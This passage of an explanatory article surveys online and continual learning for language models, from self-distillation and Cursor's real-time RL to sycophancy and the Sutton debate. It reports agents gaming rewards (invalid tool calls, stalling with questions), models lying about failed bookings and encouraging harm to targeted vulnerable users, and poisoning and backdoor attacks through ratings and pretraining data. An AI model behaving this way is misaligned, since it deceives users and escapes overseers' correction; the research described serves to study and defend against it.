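|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token of the articles | 9% | 7% |
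| Imitating answers to questions about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training; the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The model also learned three skills in sequence (using tools, answering science questions and reasoning about medical cases) and kept each one while it learned the next. When it was trained by ordinary imitation instead, its earlier skills declined quickly.

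Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation and needed 2.5 times as much computation. Its success depends on how well the model already learns in context. On science questions, it scored lower than imitation with a model of three billion weights, but four points higher with seven billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. Some of the trained models began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

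O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added single facts one at a time. After 20 facts, models that learned by distillation on their own answers correctly answered 27–31% of questions about earlier facts, compared with 13% for distillation on the teacher's answers and 46% for plain imitation of varied examples. Their model was small, and many of the facts contradicted what it knew, which may have made it a poor teacher. So far, the evidence that self-distillation works is stronger for skills and batches of documents than for a stream of individual corrections.

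### Models that write their own training data

In SEAL, a method by Zweiger and colleagues, a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. A program trains an adapter on this list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. During SEAL's own training, the model writes five lists for each passage and the program rewards the one that leads to the best answers, so the action is a piece of training data and the reward depends on how much the model learns from it.

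A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passage, and only 33.5% afterwards. It scored 39.7% when it trained on the passage and lists it had written before any reinforcement learning, and 46.3% when the much stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the lists. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% using its own lists.

SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model studied one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually fell. The rewards are also slow to compute, because each list requires training and testing a model, which takes 30–45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five lists for each takes two to three hours if the tests run one at a time. And somebody has to supply questions with known answers, which a teacher who corrects a chatbot is unlikely to do.

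*ENGRAM* (2026) is closer to what a company might need. It trains an adapter on the successful steps of an agent's past work and on data replayed from earlier updates. The new version must pass a check before release, and a separate test determines whether the agent still needs its stored notes. If the training fails, the approved version stays in place.

### Networks that produce weights directly

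All of these methods take many small training steps. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, is meant to adapt a model in one step. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that takes a query as input and outputs an adapter for a language model, whose own weights stay frozen. Developers train the hypernetwork beforehand with the usual next-token loss, so that it learns which adapters help with which queries. Its weights change slowly during training, but the adapter it produces can differ for every query.

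Other hypernetworks turn a whole document into an adapter. A system could use one to absorb a news article or a corrected manual moments after it is published. But the adapters accumulate, just as notes do. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters made this way resemble one another much more than those made by ordinary training. In their tests, merging finished adapters worked less well than combining the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents and producing one adapter from the combination. Using a single adapter keeps storage constant however many documents arrive, but an adapter of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information.

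In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and tools for running code. The model could edit its weights, compare the edited version with the original on the same problems, and then keep or discard the edit. The software blocked all gradient-based training, so any change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

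In the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. An edit from an earlier version of the experiment, which had no final check, gained 1.1 points.

The successful edit simply added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type. Afterward, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Before the edit, the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit seems to have helped mainly by letting the model finish its answers, and nothing suggests that the model learned new mathematics.

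Finding such a change still took some skill. Smaller models in the same family mostly added random noise to their weights, and one with nine billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The large model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. Its only information was that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in that matrix, limited the extreme values there and in some other matrices, and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

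Fan and colleagues present this as a step towards models that keep improving for life. But every session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier edit. It also never tried to store a new fact, such as the museum's opening days.

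## What would change if deployed language models learned online

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose what the model should learn, and nobody relied on the result. A deployed model that learned online would learn from its users, who would soon be using the changed model. At least one company has done this on a large scale.

### Cursor's code completion

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept with the Tab key or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company blog post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the model on these choices. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of data.

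Suppose the team wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Tab could earn 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so making a suggestion raises the average reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To move this threshold to 40%, the team would change the two rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

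Cursor changed Tab itself with a policy gradient, a method that makes rewarded actions more probable, instead of training a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot apparently did in 2022. The calculation is valid only for actions produced by the current version of Tab, so Cursor had to release each new version and collect fresh data before the next update. This took 1.5 to 2 hours each time.

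The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to a programmer who is trying to concentrate, but acceptance doesn't show that the code was correct.

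### Cursor's agent

Composer, Cursor's agent, edits files and runs commands to carry out a whole request. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company updated it from use:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. A program turns users' responses into rewards, based for example on whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied message.
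3. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If its results show no significant decline, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The company had already trained Composer on simulated computers, but simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. In an A/B test, where different users receive different versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for a model that already had a lot of training.

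Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. One arose because Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a real attempt at a task that Composer would complete 20% of the time scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

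The other case was harder to recognise because Cursor wants the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and under this reward it would have kept asking more and editing less. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

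Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users than in simulation but is also harder to get away with. A simulated test just records a higher score, whereas a person who wants working code will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is good when users can see the failure, but weaker when the failure is a hidden security flaw or bad advice that the user enjoys reading.

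It is unclear whether Cursor still updates a model every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) credits that model's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new training methods. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes a later model, trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from the editor. Neither announcement mentions updates from live use. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026), a Cursor employee, describes a slower cycle in which the company uses complaints and A/B tests to help write tests and training tasks for the next model.

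SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that Cursor's product had become Grok Build.

### Learning a job by doing it

The main attraction of online learning is that a model could get better at a particular job with practice, as a new employee does. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains why copying the usual reinforcement learning set-up is difficult. The developer's training computers normally can't reach the files and programs on the user's side, so they can't run the task again. And most real tasks return an error message, a changed file or a remark from the user rather than a numerical reward.

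*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for a model to learn directly from users' follow-up messages. The method is a form of self-distillation in which the copy of the model acting as teacher receives the user's next message instead of a worked example.

In one study, models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, without any ratings or reward model followed instructions better on standard benchmarks and lost none of their other measured abilities. Ordinary conversations therefore contain a signal that training can use. But training on a large mixed collection teaches a model general habits rather than specifics such as how one company does its accounts.

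The method could also teach a model to give in to mistaken objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models gave in more readily when an objection came as the next message in a conversation than when they saw both sides at once. Casual objections without any justification also swayed them. If the copy that reads the objection abandons a correct answer, training would pass the error on to the original.

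Saved notes already provide much of the expected benefit of online learning. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, letting an agent read its earlier attempts helped more than changing its weights. The case for changing the weights is stronger when a lesson is hard to put into words. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the exact behaviour of some tools is very hard to describe in a prompt, but that training can teach a model the best way to use them.

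### When the reward is a user's reaction

Cursor can check whether an edit stays in the code. In an ordinary conversation, the easiest thing to measure is whether the user liked the answer. A chatbot that learned from this would be rewarded for pleasing people, which sometimes conflicts with helping them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

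OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.66. If ratings make up 60%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78. The two score equally at 50%, so a small change in the weighting near that point can reverse which answer training favours.

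OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the users in its A/B tests liked the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

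This was an ordinary release of a new version, not online learning, and we can't tell from the incident how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy may also have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one group found it in models that had only been pretrained, although the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of feedback. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, received a thumbs up or down, and trained on the result. The users were language models instructed to react as some people plausibly would.

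The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence, it encouraged them, because they rated encouragement highly. When a booking tool failed, it told users it had made the booking, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about errors. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

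Harmful behaviour aimed at a small group of users is hard to notice. Suppose good advice earns a reward of 1 from 98% of users and −1 from the other 2%, who are vulnerable, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.96 on average. Giving harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and good advice to everyone else earns 1. Training favours the second policy, yet average satisfaction rises by 0.04, which would look like a small success in an A/B test.

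Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

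The model's written reasoning would not have reliably revealed the problem either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Real users would presumably reward harm less consistently than the simulated ones, whose reactions the team designed. But the concern doesn't depend entirely on simulation. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people with limited time judged answers from models before and after RLHF. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people approved wrong answers more often.

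In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

A developer can choose a reward that is harder to win by flattery. Cursor's measure of whether an edit survives is better than an immediate rating, and a tutoring program could use the pupil's later exam results. But delayed results are rarer, and many conversations have none. Developers also can't rely on users to correct the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

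### Trying things out on real people

A deployed model would explore by trying out responses on its users, who could be harmed, whereas AlphaZero's exploration harmed nobody. If Tab made an experimental suggestion in 1% of its 400 million daily requests, programmers would see four million of them a day. That may be acceptable when a bad suggestion takes only a second of a programmer's attention, but the same rate would be indefensible for advice about drug doses.

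Real users also provide less information per task. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, explains that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. A real user makes a request only once. This rules out GRPO in its usual form, because the average reward for a group of one is that attempt's own reward, so the difference between them is always zero. The developer needs another way to estimate the expected reward.

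Cursor taught Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation before letting it learn from users. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from.

Companies already experiment on users through A/B tests, and a language model's replies already vary at random. With online learning, this random variation would determine what the next version does, without an employee having to propose or review the change first. A developer could limit this by allowing variation only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as in a draft that the user will read before sending.

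However, a model with limited exploration can still find harmful strategies. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model with no special exploration method found such strategies through ordinary random variation in its replies, despite its earlier safety training.

### People who teach the model on purpose

Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual cautionary example of a chatbot that learns from the public. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

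The common claim that Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist is only partly established. Some of the worst posts came from a "repeat after me" feature, which copied whatever a user had typed and required no learning. Tay also made offensive remarks without that command, so it may have absorbed some material from its conversations. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how Tay learned. The episode shows that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but it is poor evidence of how their messages would change a model's weights.

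More recent experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Almog Hilel and colleagues, address that question directly. The attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. They ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and give a thumbs up whenever the false one appears. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to state the falsehood to other users, even without the attacker's prompt. The team used this method to insert invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits.

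How much poisoned feedback an attacker needs depends on the attack. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tried to plant a secret word that would make a model obey any harmful request. Corrupting 0.5% of the preference data made the reward model much less accurate on prompts that contained the word. But they had to corrupt about 5% of the data for the attack to carry over reliably to the language model. An outsider would struggle to supply 5% of the ratings for a popular chatbot.

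A large volume of honest data does not always protect a model, though. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in pretraining data that made models write gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion, even though the largest had trained on far more text. The finding may not carry over to users' ratings, because the study tested pretraining documents and gibberish is a fairly harmless result.

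Developers can limit how much any one account contributes, look for groups of accounts that rate the same way, and hold back new data until they have checked it. Each precaution takes time, which removes some of the speed that makes online learning attractive.

### Weakening earlier safety training

A model can also lose some of its safety training when nobody is attacking it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of test requests that drew harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They also showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it follow almost any harmful instruction.

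A later study by Qi and other colleagues suggested that further training can undo safety training because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where the model begins a refusal. If further training makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" slightly more probable, the rest of the answer may follow as if the model had never had safety training. The team found that limiting how much further training could change those first tokens preserved more of the safety training.

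Online reinforcement learning might do less damage than this kind of imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained by reward on their own answers kept more of their older abilities than models trained by imitation. But this protects only behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. In the simulated therapy conversations, refusing lowered the reward, so training on the model's own answers removed the refusals. A developer would need to keep testing and rewarding safe behaviour for as long as the model kept learning.

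### What a test is worth after an update

If a model changes every five hours, an outside safety evaluation that takes three weeks will end about 100 versions later. Successive versions are similar, so the results may still be informative, but less so as the changes add up.

Testing each version against the previous one can miss a steady decline. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and every update lowers that rate by a thousandth of its value. In a test of 1,000 requests, the new version would refuse about one fewer than the old one, which is well within chance variation, so every update would pass. After a year of updates every five hours, or 1,752 updates, the model would refuse about 17% of dangerous requests.

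This is close to a worst case, because real changes wouldn't all go in the same direction. The developer can catch the drop by comparing each version with the original. It is easy to see after 30 updates, or about six days, when the rate has fallen to 96%.

Problems that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the standard benchmarks that Williams and colleagues tried often showed no change in their most harmful models. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the difference in scores disappeared. The team recommends examining conversations from the model's training data, which normally only the developer has. An outside evaluator with a fixed set of questions may never describe a user in the way that triggers the harmful behaviour.

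One safety advantage of fast updates is that a developer can also correct mistakes quickly. When OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o, it changed the model's instructions the same night and took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. A company that releases versions several times a day has to be good at correcting mistakes, which also requires noticing them and keeping the old versions.

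### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on online learning that applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

The Act calls this a feedback loop. Suppose a program scores job applicants and learns from the job performance of those hired. If it wrongly gives graduates of one college low scores, the employer hires none of them, and the program never receives the data that would correct its mistake.

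The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The rule would not normally apply to a general chat assistant or a code editor.

The Act normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. Under Article 43, changes made by continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned for them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents.

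The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and its final guidance for AI followed two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
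- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would specify which scans the maker will use, how many strokes each new version must find in a fixed test set, and what happens if it finds fewer. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without seeking approval again. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside the plan.

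Both sets of rules suit a system with a defined task and a measurable result. They would be much harder to apply to a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance what it might learn from millions of people. A developer could still commit to fixed limits, such as a minimum refusal rate, that every version must meet.

### One shared model or many personal copies

Most of these problems depend on who shares the changed weights. Cursor updated one model for many users and tested each version before releasing it. A developer could instead give each user a copy of the model, or a small adapter, that learns only from that user, but the copies would then become increasingly different from one another.

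| Problem | One shared model, tested before each update | Many personal copies |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken lesson | Affects everyone, but many people may notice it | Affects one user, and perhaps nobody else ever sees it |
| Poisoned feedback | An attacker can reach strangers | Strangers can't reach the copy through their ratings, though a web page or document it learns from might |
| Flattery | The model learns what pleases people on average, or recognisable groups of them | The copy learns what pleases this user |
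| Private information | One user's secrets could appear in another's answers | Secrets stay in one copy, if the developer keeps the copies separate |
| Testing | One version at a time | As many versions as users |
| Undoing a bad update | Restore one earlier version | Find the affected copies and restore each, losing what each had since learned |

Poisoning and leaks of private information are mainly problems for a shared model. A personal copy avoids most of them, but it makes flattery worse and testing harder. Williams and colleagues expect the harmful encouragement they found to be worse in models adapted to individual users. A copy that learns only from a user who rewards such encouragement can adopt it without first having to distinguish that user from others, as a shared model must.

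If a million users each had an adapter that updated once a day, the developer would have a million new versions to test every day. Automated tests could cover some of that work, and the developer could limit what an adapter can change. But expert testers, who came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem, could examine only a tiny sample.

The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer's plan to cover changes that are the same on every device or changes that adapt a device to one hospital or patient. The manufacturer has to say which it intends.

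Jackson and colleagues mention versions of Composer for particular organisations as a middle option. A company's programmers could share a version that would learn their coding habits without passing them to competitors. There would be few enough versions to test each one, and enough people using each to notice if it got worse. But a bad habit shared by the whole company would still earn a reward.

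## The dispute over human text and experience as routes to general intelligence

Cursor's Composer learned from its users, but it started as a language model trained on human text. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who invented temporal-difference learning, think AI should rely far more on experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will soon learn mainly by interacting with the world, and that the data from these interactions will far exceed the human data used today.

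Sutton goes further. He thinks language models are the wrong starting point for general intelligence, the ability to learn and do nearly anything a person can. He made this case in the interview with Patel and again in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and a former student. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have produced a finite amount of useful text, and language models are close to using it up.
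2. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs.
3. Methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that improve with more computation.
4. Language models rely on human knowledge and stop learning once they are in use, so they are the wrong foundation.

The conclusion is Sutton's own. "Welcome to the Era of Experience", his joint paper with David Silver, says that imitating people is not enough, but it counts DeepSeek's R1, a language model, as an early sign of the change it predicts. Sutton also argues that language models have no goals, but this is true only of models that have never been trained with rewards.

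### Running out of text

Silver and Sutton believe developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. They add that text can't contain a discovery nobody has made yet.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by trial and error, using a program that checks every step of a proof.

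But AlphaProof started from human proofs, so it doesn't show that human data is a bad place to begin. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel borrows a comparison between training text and fossil fuels, which are finite but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. The limited supply of text is a reason to move beyond it eventually, and Patel agrees that most future learning will come from experience.

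Laboratories also try to get past the limit with synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Sutton calls this a big mistake, because a small program can only produce a small, inaccurate world. Javed objects that people still have to decide which examples are worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like, whereas the drone could instead learn by flying.

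Their interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. But the need for human judgement varies a lot between fields. A proof checker can accept or reject 100 million proofs without an expert reading any of them. Language models that write and test programs get data in much the same way, so where a program can check the result, developers already have a source of data besides human text.

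### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed call their second premise the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents, each about as complex as the one trying to understand it. Even the two largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to use rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

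An agent with limited memory has a reason to keep learning even if the world doesn't change. Suppose there are a million facts about a city, 1,000 of which matter in any one neighbourhood, and an agent has room for 1,000. If it stores 1,000 at random before it arrives, on average only one will matter in the neighbourhood it is in. If it can replace old facts with new ones as it moves around, it can know all 1,000 that matter there.

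The example is an unfair test of pretraining, which mostly teaches knowledge that is useful in many places. But no amount of pretraining can teach a model what a particular client likes or how a particular office handles invoices. Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning such things as they work, and Patel agreed that an AI would need to do the same.

They disagree about what kind of learning this takes. Sutton says that in a system that learns continually, new information goes into the weights. Yet he and Silver write in a footnote to their paper that a reinforcement learning agent may adapt "by any means", including in context. By that definition, an agent that improves by reading notes on its earlier attempts is already learning from experience. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, also counts in-context learning and memory files as ways for a model to adapt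 while in use.

Javed's best example of what notes might not achieve is relearning to walk after losing proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. People who lose it can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a skill that had worked for decades. Reading a note that told them to watch their feet would not be enough to give them this new skill.

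Patel accepts that language models lack continual learning and that this is a real gap, but thinks it may be possible to add. For example, a model could call its own fine-tuning as a tool when a problem no longer fits in its context, and rewards could teach it when to do so. SEAL, the method where a model writes its own training data, is an early version of this idea, though the model still forgets. Patel says he doesn't know how well such techniques will work.

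Sutton says an agent could learn a great deal even though its reward is a single number, because most of its knowledge wouldn't come from the reward. In his design, the agent also learns a model of what its actions lead to, and it can improve that model with everything it observes. MuZero learned such a model and planned with it in 2019, although Sutton says the field has no examples of a program doing this. Javed's narrower claim, that existing programs don't plan with abstractions they discovered themselves, is more accurate. An example of such an abstraction is "take a flight to another city", which covers thousands of smaller actions.

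### The bitter lesson

The third premise comes from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into programs over about 70 years of AI. In his account, this helped at first, but search and learning, which improve with more computation, eventually did better. Go fits this pattern well. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and successors that learned without them beat it.

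Researchers at the leading laboratories often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of larger language models. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They turn enormous amounts of computation into ability, as the lesson recommends, but they depend on what people have written, and he expects this to hold them back.

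Patel also argues on Sutton's behalf that most of the computation used on a language model goes into running it for users, and that the model learns nothing from this. That is a great waste if the aim is to make the best use of computation.

Karpathy largely accepts the criticism. People write the pretraining text, select the examples for fine-tuning and adjust the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody has an algorithm that could learn in the world from experience alone. However, he doubts that AlphaZero proves such an algorithm is possible, because Go is a closed game with simple rules, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe".

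The lesson is also a weaker argument against using text than it may sound. Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this happens because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect learning. He also called the lesson an observation about one period of history that need not apply to the next 70 years.

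Even if the pattern continues, a method that is eventually overtaken could still reach general intelligence first. AlphaGo was already superhuman when AlphaZero overtook it. The laboratories that start with human text have also been using more and more computation for learning from reward.

### Starting from text

In 2025 Sutton rejected the idea that text gives a model a useful starting point for later learning. He said that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that a language model has no truth to check its beliefs against. Patel replies that rewards for correct proofs and working programs provide that check, and that a model has to learn from text before it can earn those rewards. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone not to boil milk to pasteurise it because people will drink it cold.

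By 2026 the two sides had moved closer. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, which is an objection more to how developers use language models than to starting with pretraining.

But Javed doesn't think developers could simply switch on continual learning in an existing model. He and Sutton plan to give every weight its own learning rate and have the network learn those rates along with the weights. Suppose a new example would normally lower two weights by 0.1 each. If many older skills depend on the first weight, its learning rate might have fallen to a hundredth of the second's, so it would drop by only 0.001. The new example would then do little damage to the old skills.

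The second part of the plan is continual backpropagation, which kept small networks able to learn by resetting little-used units. Javed thinks developers would need to train a new foundation model from scratch, because a network has to learn its learning rates throughout training. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" this way and hopes to demonstrate it within a couple of years. If the method works only in new networks, today's models would be a poor foundation because of their training algorithm, but a new model could still learn from text.

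Sutton also argues that animals learn without any such start. Nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and squirrels don't go to school, yet both learn about the world by trying things and seeing what happens. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that much human knowledge, such as how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, is too complicated for one person to discover, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered this copying a small addition to trial and error.

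Karpathy questions whether animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained policy does. Most of that ability comes from evolution and is inherited through DNA. AI developers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain models on text from the internet, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution".

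He concludes that developers are making "ghosts", which are imperfect copies of humanity's documents with some further training on top, and that these differ in kind from animals. He thinks further training may make the ghosts more like animals, or they may stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be extremely useful.

The zebra is good evidence against the claim that learning should start from nothing, but not against Sutton's claim that it should never stop, since zebras keep learning all their lives. Evolution also selected animals for how well they survived, not for how well they imitated a record of other animals. To avoid starting over each time, Sutton proposes copying an agent that has already learned and letting each copy continue from there. This would save later agents a lot of learning, but the first one would still need a way to begin.

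### Theorems that were not in the text

When Patel and Sutton spoke in 2025, the best evidence that language models could reason well was their gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems are hard, but the people who set them already know the answers. In 2026, language models began to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and guided the approach for much of the way. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model, without human input, found the core of a much faster method for a famous logic problem. Many published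 results had assumed that no such method existed.

These results are strong evidence against the conclusion that text is the wrong place to start. Silver and Sutton wrote that agents trained mainly on human data and human judgement "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Claude learned from human text first and went beyond that knowledge. However, it has also learned from rewards, and the proofs don't show how much each kind of training contributed. If the rewards were essential, the results support the joint paper's prediction that experience would lead to new discoveries, but they still count against Sutton's view of language models.

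AI results in mathematics have little bearing on the big world hypothesis. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. In 2026 he added that the possible steps in a proof are known, and that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, determines exactly where each step leads. Nobody can calculate how a new client will react or how a motor will wear out in the same way.

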